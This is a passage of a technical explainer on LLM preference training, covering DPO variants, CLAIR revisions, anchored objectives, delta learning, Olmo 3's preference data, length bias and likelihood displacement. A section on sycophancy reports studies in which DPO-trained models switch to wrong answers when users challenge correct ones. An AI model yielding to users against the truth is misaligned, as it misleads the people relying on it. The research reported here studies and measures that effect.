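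That conclusion depends on the unit of measurement. Training adjusts parameters, not probabilities directly, and DPO's two pushes are equal when measured in log-probabilities. Measured the same way, ASFT's push on the loser is β times a factor of π_l/(1 − π_l). This factor is practically zero for a whole response, because the 50-token loser in the example has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²². The published formula doesn't normalise for length, so it is almost pure SFT on the winner. Using a per-token average, as ORPO does, would raise the factor to 0.58 and give the loser a real effect on training.

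## What does a preference pair leave unspecified?

NCA, Cal-DPO and every objective with an SFT term raise the winner's probability. This helps only if the winner is a good response for the model to imitate, and a preference label doesn't contain that information. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls preference training underspecified because a label doesn't show which of the many differences between two responses led to the preference, or whether the winner is better than what the model already writes.

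### One label, many differences

An annotator may prefer an answer because it gets a date right, but that answer may also be longer, friendlier and formatted as a list. DPO uses only the probabilities of the two whole responses, so training can reduce the loss by making the model more accurate, more long-winded or more likely to use lists. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, where each pair consists of two replies to the same Reddit post, and the replies may have little else in common.

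Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out where DPO leads with such data. Let π_w and π_l be the distributions of winners and losers for a prompt, and assume that each pair combines independent draws from the two. The model that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

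Training makes any feature that is more common among winners than losers more probable, whatever the reason for the imbalance. The exponent also turns small imbalances into large ones. Suppose the losers come from the reference model, which uses a list in 50% of its responses, and 60% of the winners contain a list. If lists are the only difference, the optimal model uses them 60% of the time with β = 1, but 98% of the time with β = 0.1. Real runs usually stop well short of the optimum, but training still moves the model towards it, even if no annotator cared about lists.

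### Winners that are worse than the model

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset in which the winners tend to score 8/10 for quality and the losers 6/10, and a model whose responses already score 9/10. Every label is correct, yet training could make the model worse. Probabilities sum to one, so raising the winners' probability leaves less for the model's usual, better responses. If 10% of its responses became like the winners, its average would fall from 9 to 8.9.

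The winning response in a preference pair can plausibly be worse than what the model being trained would have written. About 80% of the winners in UltraFeedback came from models that ranked below Llama-3-8B-Instruct in Chatbot Arena. That ranking compares whole models, so some of those winners are probably still better than what Llama would have written. The single-response labels that KTO uses have the same problem, because a good example for a weak model can be a bad one for a stronger model.

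The argument isn't decisive, though. A pair also indicates which response is better, and a model that learns what separates a 6 from an 8 might use that difference to improve its own responses past 9, which is the idea behind "delta learning". Lowering the probability of the 8/10 winner isn't obviously safe either, because that probability has to go to other responses, and the pair contains no information about which of them are better.

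### CLAIR: revising the model's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), which makes the two responses in a pair similar so that fewer differences could explain the preference label. The model in training answers a prompt, and its answer becomes the rejected response. A stronger model then improves that answer with as few changes as possible, and the revision becomes the preferred response. The researchers prompt the stronger model to act as a teacher correcting a student, to make the answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needs no correction.

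In one of their examples, the model counts two Parisian restaurants in a table and then, a line later, counts three. The revision corrects the first count, but it also adds a remark about Paris's status as a culinary capital and drops the original answer's closing question. Even this pair therefore mixes a correction with changes of style.

To test whether the small contrast matters, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at the time one of the most competitive open models. GPT-4 Turbo revised responses for one dataset, supplied the stronger model's responses for another, and judged the on-policy responses for a third. The fourth, off-policy dataset used responses and judgments already in UltraFeedback.

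| Dataset | Loser | Winner | Pairs left after filtering | Shared tokens | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's response | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 29,000 | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Llama's response | another response from Llama | 32,000 | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | another model's response | another model's response | 29,000 | 18% | 1,203 |
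| Stronger Preferred | Llama's response | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | 29,000 | 24% | 1,607 |

"Shared tokens" is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both responses divided by the number that appear in either. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues write that CLAIR has the best contrasts "by a wide margin". The margin is wide over Stronger Preferred, but the on-policy pairs are nearly as similar as CLAIR's. A revision that takes over 1,100 single-character edits is also large for one described as "minimal".

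### APO: choosing the direction

Anchored preference optimisation (APO) deals with the question of whether the winner is better than the model. It is a family of objectives that constrain the two scores separately instead of only their difference. Write s_w and s_l for the winner's and loser's scores, each β times the log-ratio as in DPO. The two main variants are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l)$$

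$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}}=\sigma(s_w)-\sigma(s_w-s_l)$$

APO-zero raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, which suits winners that are better than the model's own responses. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the loser's more than the winner's, and suits a model that already writes better responses than the winners.

The paper also derives a paired version of KTO, which keeps KTO's reference point:

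$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO-pair}}=-\sigma(s_w-\beta\,\mathrm{KL})-\sigma(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}-s_l)$$

The paired KTO loss pushes the winner's score above the KL term, which is never negative, and the loser's score below it, so the loser's score can still be positive. With the KL term set to zero, paired KTO equals APO-zero minus 1. Apart from that constant, the two losses differ only in their anchor.

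The gradients of all three losses contain the factor δ(s) = σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), the slope of the logistic function. It peaks at 0.25 when s = 0 and shrinks towards zero as s moves away in either direction. APO-zero pushes the winner up with weight δ(s_w) and the loser down with weight δ(s_l). Both weights are 0.25 at the start of training. With β = 0.1, a weight halves once that response's log-ratio reaches about 18 in either direction. The gradients therefore saturate, so a response whose probability has already changed a great deal has almost no further effect on the model.

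APO-down is less symmetrical. Its net push on the winner is δ(s_w − s_l) − δ(s_w), which is zero at the start, while the loser is pushed down with a weight of 0.25. For the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 from the earlier sections, APO-down pushes the loser down with a weight of 0.235 and the winner down with a weight of only 0.013. The downward push on the winner increases as the margin grows.

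D'Oosterlinck and colleagues cite the KTO paper's argument that such saturation makes training more robust, because pairs that the model orders very wrongly no longer dominate it. But for pairs that the model already orders well, DPO's weight shrinks faster than APO-zero's. With scores of 2 for the winner and −3 for the loser, DPO's weight is 0.007, while APO-zero's weight for raising the winner's score is 0.105.

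Developers using APO have to determine for themselves whether the winning responses are better than the model's own responses, then choose the variant accordingly. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used training tool, gives the same rule, and Hugging Face used APO-zero for its SmolLM3 model. A dataset can contain winners of both kinds, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that future work could use a reward model to pick the variant for each pair.

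### The experiment

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each of the four datasets with DPO, paired KTO, APO-zero, APO-down and SFT on the winning responses alone. Each run lasted 18 epochs, and they saved a checkpoint after every epoch. All runs used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the preference objectives all used β = 0.1, so the researchers did not tune these settings separately for each objective. They scored every checkpoint on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, which have different questions. Before this training, the model scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

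The table gives the change from those scores in percentage points, averaged over the 18 checkpoints, with June first and August second.

| Dataset | DPO | Paired KTO | SFT | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | −1.68 / +2.77 | +0.79 / +2.92 | −1.63 / +0.92 | +2.93 / +4.39 | −5.22 / −3.61 |
| On-policy judge | +0.56 / +2.71 | −0.51 / +1.13 | −0.91 / +2.55 | +0.02 / +2.19 | +1.60 / +3.06 |
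| Off-policy judge | −0.74 / +2.85 | −2.89 / +1.18 | −1.63 / +0.42 | −1.99 / +1.26 | +0.64 / +3.52 |
| Stronger Preferred | −6.94 / −4.40 | −5.21 / +0.50 | +0.49 / +2.73 | −2.72 / −12.02 | −12.51 / +0.16 |

These figures come from the 2025 journal version of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' paper. The preprint differs only for SFT on CLAIR, where it repeats the June figures for SFT on the on-policy data. For SFT on the off-policy data, both versions list a best June change of −1.95 and a mean of −1.63. The best change cannot be lower than the mean, so at least one of these numbers is wrong.

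APO-zero on CLAIR gave the best single result, a gain of 7.65 points on the June version, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. It also had the highest mean on both versions. More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, where the score rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

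The results mostly fit the prediction about direction. APO-zero did best and APO-down did badly on the CLAIR data, where the winners should be better than Llama's own answers. APO-down did best on the off-policy data, where the winners were mostly from weaker models. The on-policy results are less clear, because each winner is the better of two Llama responses and so should be only slightly better than Llama's average. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues count the on-policy result as another success for APO-zero, whose best checkpoint gained 4.65 points on the June version, compared with 3.65 for APO-down. But APO-down had the higher mean on both versions.

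On Stronger Preferred, most preference objectives made the model worse, and DPO lost 6.94 points on average on the June version of the benchmark. SFT on the same winning answers raised the mean on both versions, and the harm appeared only when training contrasted those answers with Llama's own. Pan and colleagues' formula suggests that this happened because GPT-4 Turbo and Llama answered independently. Every habit that distinguishes the two models then counts as a reason for the label, and β = 0.1 exaggerates it. In a CLAIR pair, the winner copies much of the loser, so many of those habits appear in both answers and cancel out.

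Pan and colleagues found in their experiments that better winners consistently improved DPO when the losers stayed the same, while changing the losers made little difference. They conclude that contrast helps mainly because high-contrast pairs tend to have better winners. Stronger Preferred is a counterexample to this, at least for pairs in which one model always wins.

Mislabelled pairs may also explain the collapse. Llama's answer must sometimes have been better than GPT-4 Turbo's, and Stronger Preferred labels those pairs wrongly. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) show that such mislabelling can hurt performance. They paired responses from Gemma 2 9B and the weaker Mistral 7B, then labelled the same pairs once with a reward model and once by always preferring Gemma. The reward model scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of pairs, so the fixed rule reversed about 30% of the labels.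 After DPO on the reward model's labels, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 14.2% to 20.0%. With the fixed rule, it fell to 10.3%. They tested two Llama models on four scores each, and the fixed rule lowered six of the eight scores.

Huang and Goyal also tested whether small differences are enough by themselves. They chose pairs from several responses by Llama 2 7B to each prompt. The AlpacaEval score rose from 12.6% to 22.4% when they selected for both a small overall difference and a large quality gap, but only to 14.8% when they selected for a small difference alone. So removing irrelevant differences helps much more when a real difference in quality remains.

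D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call CLAIR's contrastiveness a major driver of performance. The comparison with Stronger Preferred supports this, but the comparison with the on-policy data gives weaker support. With DPO, CLAIR's mean was 2.2 points lower than that of the on-policy data in June and about the same in August. CLAIR was clearly better only with APO-zero and paired KTO. They also ran length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 on the two best checkpoints of each run, where the largest gain was 7.63 points for APO-down on the on-policy data, compared with 5.08 for APO-zero on CLAIR. CLAIR also needs a stronger model to write the revisions, and the developer of the strongest model doesn't have one.

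### Is APO more stable?

The paper's abstract describes APO as a "more stable alignment objective". The evidence for this is good if stability means control over whether probabilities rise or fall. On 100 held-out pairs from each dataset, APO-zero consistently produced the highest scores for both responses and APO-down the lowest. DPO followed APO-zero at first, then behaved like APO-down for the rest of training.

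If stability means that scores vary little between checkpoints, the evidence is mixed. On the June version, the standard deviation across the 18 checkpoints was:

| Dataset | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | 1.73 | 1.98 | 1.55 |
| On-policy judge | 1.61 | 1.66 | 0.95 |
| Off-policy judge | 1.15 | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Stronger Preferred | 1.03 | 1.40 | 4.97 |

APO-zero varied more than DPO on all four datasets. APO-down varied less than DPO on three, most clearly on the on-policy data, and far more on Stronger Preferred. In the August version, APO-zero varied less than DPO on CLAIR (0.89 versus 1.40) and on the on-policy data, but not on the other two datasets. Across both versions, APO-zero had a smaller spread than DPO in two of eight comparisons, and APO-down did in five. Spread is also a crude measure of stability, since a run that improves smoothly for 18 epochs has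 a larger spread than one that fluctuates around a constant level.

Whether training appears to help often depends on the test version. Only 7 of the 20 mean changes are positive in June, but 17 are in August. The original model's June score, based on 988 questions, has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and any error in it shifts all 20 June changes together. Comparisons between objectives avoid this shared error but still vary between versions. APO-zero's mean lead over DPO on CLAIR was 4.6 points in June and 1.6 in August.

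The oddest disagreement is on Stronger Preferred, where APO-zero dropped from −2.72 in June to −12.02 in August while APO-down rose from −12.51 to +0.16. In the other 18 combinations, the August mean was between 1.5 and 5.7 points higher than the June mean. The two August results may be swapped in the published table, since switching them back would make both objectives behave much like the other combinations.

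Choosing the best checkpoint inflates the headline gain. If all 18 checkpoints of the APO-zero run on CLAIR were equally good and their scores fluctuated with the observed standard deviation of 1.98, the highest would on average be about 3.6 points above the mean, which is most of the gap between the mean gain of 2.93 and the best gain of 7.65. Picking a checkpoint on one benchmark version and reporting its score on the other would avoid this bias. On the best August checkpoints, APO-zero's lead over DPO shrinks from 7.1 points to 0.9.

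D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report in an appendix that they also trained with an unpaired version of APO-zero, which treats the winner and the loser as separate examples. APO-zero is already a sum of one term for each response, so the loss is the same up to a constant, and the main change is in how training batches the responses. Yet on CLAIR the mean gain fell from 2.93 to −1.49 points in June and from 4.39 to 1.13 in August, and the best June gain fell from 7.65 to 1.40. Unpairing the responses made about as much difference as replacing APO-zero with DPO.

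The experiment has no repeated seeds, so it can't show how much of any lead would remain in a second run. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, later ran each of 20 objectives five times, using its published default settings. The study lists one method as "APO" without naming the variant. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.1% with APO, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points across the five runs, and 49.8% with DPO, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. However, a software bug kept the seed from changing the order of the data in many of the study's runs.

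## What does a model learn from unintended differences between paired responses?

Preference training can improve a model that already writes better answers than the preferred responses in its data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the quality gap, or delta, within each pair, which they think can matter more than the quality of the preferred response. But the model can also learn from other differences between the two responses, such as length and formatting.

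### The delta learning experiments

Geng and colleagues first counted the bold section headings in each response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 before this training. SFT on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the labels reversed lowered the original average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs where both responses had three headings hardly changed it.

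The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that the Allen Institute for AI had instruction-tuned but not yet trained on preferences. For each prompt, a small model generated the preferred response and an even smaller model from the same family generated the rejected one, and no judge compared the two. Before DPO, the 8B model scored 76.0% on GSM8K and averaged 57.2% across 11 benchmarks.

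| Preference data | GSM8K score of winner's source | GSM8K score of loser's source | 8B model's GSM8K score after DPO | 8B model's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 75.7 | 44.4 | 81.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 66.2 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 77.7 | 66.2 | 83.4 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own preference data | many models | many models | 84.2 | 63.0 |

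SFT on the Llama 3B answers lowered the GSM8K score, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the 1B model's, raised it by 5.5 points. However, the 3B model was only 0.3 points behind the 8B model on GSM8K, so these preferred answers were not weak. The Qwen 1.5B pairs are better evidence that training on pairs can help even when the preferred answers are weak, because those answers came from a model almost 10 points behind and the score still rose by 3.8 points.

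The Qwen 3B pairs matched Tülu 3's own data, which required much larger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgments. Qwen 3B is weak on average, but it scored 63.1% on MATH, a harder math benchmark, compared with 31.2% for the model being trained.

Geng and colleagues varied the quality gap between paired responses by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways and having GPT-4o grade the responses on a five-point scale. The benchmark average after DPO rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Preferred responses from the 1.5B model, which was far weaker than the model being trained, helped less than expected from their gap. Training on pairs that preferred the 72B model's response to the 32B or 14B model's made the model worse. Both responses became less probable in those runs, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was unlearning good behavior, since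 even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The student, its two teachers and the ideal classifier are each a direction in a high-dimensional space, and accuracy depends only on the angle to the ideal direction. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training moves the student along the difference between the two teachers' directions, which initially improves its accuracy if

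$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;>\;\alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\;e_c-e_r\rangle$$

Here e is each classifier's error, the part of its unit-length direction perpendicular to the ideal direction. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other. The right side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's error, which is unlikely for random errors in many dimensions. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

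Even then, along with the useful signal, the student picks up some of e_c − e_r, the difference between the teachers' errors. Accuracy still improves on balance if training stops at the right time. In real models from one family, habits are also shared and systematic rather than random.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that delta learning also works for reasoning models. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's. The trained model did about as well as one trained on pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, in which a checker had confirmed that the preferred solution was correct and the rejected one was wrong. Taking the preferred solutions from stronger models hardly changed the math scores but steadily improved results on science and code.

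Lee and colleagues also paired correct and incorrect solutions from a single model in all four possible ways. Math accuracy rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when incorrect solutions were preferred over correct ones. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of the gain may also not depend on which response is preferred, since the four results were so close.

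### How Olmo 3 used the idea

The Allen Institute for AI built the preference data for its Olmo 3 models around delta learning. For the reasoning version, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes 200,000 prompts, with all preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and all rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B. The 7B model averaged 70.3% on ten benchmarks after SFT. Further SFT on the preferred responses reduced the average to 64.5%, with lower scores on all ten, while DPO raised it to 72.9%.

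The developers' explanation is that the preferred responses were weaker than the data the model had already imitated. But Qwen3 32B, which wrote those responses, averaged 83.2% on those benchmarks, so they came from a much stronger model than the one in training. The experiment shows that DPO can improve a model using responses on which SFT fails, but it is not evidence that a model can learn from answers worse than its own.

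Reinforcement learning with rewards assigned by a program or another model also worked better after DPO. In single runs, the average was 74.1% with DPO first and 71.9% without it.

The non-reasoning version, Olmo 3 Instruct, uses about 260,000 pairs. Nearly half again prefer a response from Qwen3 32B over one from Qwen3 0.6B, and a similar number come from a pool of models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When the developers first switched to a newer judge and newer models in the pool, the new data did no better than the old. They suspected the responses had all become too good to differ much, so they made the rejected responses worse.

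| Preference data for the 7B Instruct model | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous generation, OLMo 2 | 55.5 |
| New pool and judge | 55.4 |
| + always include weak models in the pool | 56.3 |
| + always use the worst response as the loser | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 57.6 |
| Both sources together | 60.4 |

The developers call the two sources complementary. Combining them raised the average score from 57.6 to 60.4, but about 70% of that gain came from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where the score rose from 49.5% to 66.9%. Scores on the other eight benchmarks rose by about one point on average.

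AlpacaEval and logic puzzle scores peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while competition math scores were still rising. The developers therefore tuned the dataset size along with the learning rate.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Olmo 3 also learned from its preference data to give in when users challenge correct answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer correctly. In a second message, they challenged the answer in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself. The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

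For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT model on parts of the data:

| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement rate |
|---|---|
| DPO, all data | 31.6% |
| DPO, GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B only | 38.1% |
| DPO, the same Qwen3 pairs with labels swapped | 0.6% |
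| SFT on the winners | 21.3% |

Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B 0.6% of the time, but the trained model ended up far more sycophantic than either. Similarly, the model trained to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two wrote 81 headings. Pan and colleagues' formula predicts such exaggeration when one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones, because DPO then amplifies sycophancy along with many other differences between them.

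The pairs themselves do not appear to favor agreeing with the user. Blank and colleagues found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected the model on a fact, and the winning response gave in to the user in none of them. A language model judge labeled 5.9% of winners and 6.4% of losers as agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

Across 15 more models trained on pairs from other sources, the logarithm of the ratio of the two sources' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the result. Comparing OLMo 2 7B with OLMo 2 32B separates the effect of sycophancy from that of size, because the smaller model is more sycophantic. Preferring the 7B model's responses raised the trained model's sycophancy rate to 17.9%, while preferring the 32B model's left it at 11.9%.

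The ratio can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet preferring its responses roughly doubled the rate, to 24.5%. Llama 3B and 1B have similar rates, but preferring the 3B model's responses gave a rate of 21.9%. These cases weaken Blank and colleagues' suggestion that developers should draw winners and losers from models with similar sycophancy.

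Changing the objective didn't help either. KTO, both APO variants, IPO, ORPO and SimPO gave rates between 32% and 45%. The highest figure, for APO-down, is unreliable because almost half of that model's second answers contained no readable choice.

Blank and colleagues also tried filtering the data. They ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between winner and loser in the model's internal activations matched the change that DPO had caused. Removing the top 60,000 pairs had little effect, although the same method had worked for a different unwanted behavior. Random subsets of the Qwen3 pairs gave 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 33.0% with 100,000, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. Swapping the labels removes the sycophancy but lowers the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56.3% to 39.3%.

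The most promising remedy is to have a judge choose among responses from many models. Training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which was built that way, lowered Tülu-3-8B's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen3 32B's responses as preferred and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

These rates come from challenges that don't name an alternative answer. When the user named a specific wrong option, Olmo-3-7B already gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT, and DPO barely changed that rate. So DPO extended an existing weakness to vaguer pressure. Some of the vaguer challenges are direct orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", so part of the increase could be greater obedience to instructions.

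### When one model always wins

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ask whether such habits also reduce benchmark scores. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction p_c of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction p_r. A classifier that sees only the bullet points, and guesses when they don't distinguish the responses, picks the winner with accuracy

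$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Suppose all the preferred responses come from one model and all the rejected ones from another, and a stylistic habit appears in 80% of the first model's responses and 30% of the second's. Choosing the response with the habit, and guessing when both or neither have it, identifies the preferred response 75% of the time without any information about quality. More data from the same two models doesn't lower this figure. Drawing responses from many models lowers it, provided the habit isn't more common among the better ones.

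Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, which was built using many models and a judge, and replaced its responses with those of a single pair of models. They trained seven models on the original and modified versions. The table shows changes in average benchmark score, in percentage points. The average covers four benchmarks for OLMo 2 1B and seven for the other models.

| Model trained | Original data | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Mean of five single pairs | Nine models, no judge |
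|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | +4.80 | +0.46 | −0.14 | |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 | | |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 | | |

Training on the original data almost always worked better than training on a single pair, though for Mistral, two of the five single pairs did at least as well. During training, models learned to rank the single-pair data about 27% more accurately, but their benchmark results did not improve as much. Curci and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models were exploiting shortcuts. On math problems, a classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and answer markers, distinguished one pair's preferred responses from its rejected ones almost perfectly.

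It is less certain that shortcuts cause the poor scores. Using nine generators raised the average for three of four models, but it also introduced different models, which could explain the gain. Mixing the generators from the five single pairs was a cleaner test of diversity, and it changed the four averages by only +0.24, +0.39, −0.04 and +0.35 points. Most of the advantage of the original data may therefore come from the judge. The single-pair runs were also very sensitive to the learning rate, and a rate of 10⁻⁶ often caused severe damage.

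### Response length

Length is the easiest of these differences to measure, and researchers have studied it the longest. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on conversations in which the preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them even longer.

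Their remedy subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the DPO derivation with this reward gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(\rho_w-\rho_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

where ρ is a response's log-ratio and |y| its length in tokens. The plus sign may look wrong for a penalty, but it gives longer winners a head start, so the loss has less reason to push them up. With α = 0.01, a winner that is 100 tokens longer than the loser starts with a gradient weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5. One that is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73.

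The length penalty brought response lengths close to those of the SFT model without significantly changing the overall win rate. At equal average length, penalized models beat ordinary DPO models by 15 to 20 points. However, the penalized models in that comparison used a smaller β, so they could also move further from the reference model.

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the response's length. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in a 500-token winner and a 100-token loser. The ordinary log-ratio gap widens by 8 even though the model has learned nothing about which response is better, while the normalised gap doesn't change.

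Results with this loss have varied. Meng and colleagues found that normalisation clearly helped DPO in only one of their settings, where the data had a strong length bias. *Tulu 3* (2024) compared DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting model overall. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term meant to preserve the probability mass of responses, and AlpacaEval results were worse without it. The full method still lost an average of 0.98 points over seven reasoning benchmarks. DPO lost 2.80, while DPO with an added SFT term gained 3.88.

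Normalisation changes how tokens count in the loss, but longer responses still win more often in the data. In Olmo 3's unfiltered Qwen3 pairs, the winner was at least 564 tokens longer than the loser in a fifth of cases. For the chat and multi-turn data, the developers kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on math benchmarks, where long answers help. After reinforcement learning, however, the model with length control performed better, and its training was steadier. The developers think shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit in that stage.

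Controlling length doesn't remove the other shortcuts. Curci and colleagues used length-normalised DPO throughout, and their OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias, yet most models still did worse when trained on those pairs than on the original data.

### Do winners have to be better than the model?

For SFT, yes. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, SFT helped only when the responses came from a stronger model.

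For DPO, the evidence supports a weaker requirement, that the winner shouldn't be much worse than the model and should be clearly better than the loser. Pan and colleagues found that the choice of loser hardly matters, which fits this requirement if their pairs already had large gaps in quality. Olmo 3's developers started with gaps that were too small, and using worse losers helped. Findings about winners still conflict. Pan and colleagues found that better winners kept improving DPO, while Geng and colleagues found little benefit once the winners matched the model.

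Good preferred answers and a large quality gap aren't enough either, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found when they trained Llama to prefer GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own. The rejected answers had Llama's own good traits, whereas Olmo 3's rejected answers came from a tiny third model whose traits were less worth keeping. Training length may also matter, since the Llama runs lasted 18 epochs and Olmo 3's lasted one.

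Curci and colleagues' failures are harder to reconcile with delta learning. Geng and colleagues raised OLMo 2 7B's average benchmark score from 50.0% to 55.0% using a single pair of Qwen models, slightly more than with the model's original preference data. Curci and colleagues saw almost no improvement from single pairs with the 1B model of the same family. The two experiments differ in the size of the trained model, the generators, the prompts and the benchmarks, and no study has varied these one at a time.

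## Why can training make the preferred response less likely?

When Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer a 72B model's responses to a 32B model's, both models' responses became less likely. This happens often with DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The loss falls as intended, but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls too. Since probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely, and the harm depends on which ones.

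### What the loss leaves free

DPO's loss depends only on the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's. Suppose the winner and loser each have probability 0.10 before training, and β = 0.1. The table shows two ways training could change the model.

| | Before training | Both fall | Winner rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Loser | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| All other responses | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
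| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

When the probabilities of both responses fall, the log-ratio is log 0.5 = −0.69 for the preferred response and log 0.1 = −2.30 for the rejected one. The gap is 1.61, the margin is 0.161 and the loss is 0.616. When the preferred response's probability rises to 0.50 instead, the gap is the same, so the loss is too. The loss has no term for the other responses, although their total probability grows to 0.94 when both fall and halves when the preferred response rises.

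The derivation of DPO doesn't rule out the preferred response becoming less likely either. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss follows from a weaker version of the RLHF objective that penalises departures from the reference model only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every labelled response, the optimal model under this weaker objective gives each labelled response at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

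### How one response drags down the other

The loss permits displacement, but the gradient also asks for a more probable winner. The trouble is that both responses share the model's parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small DPO step does:

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

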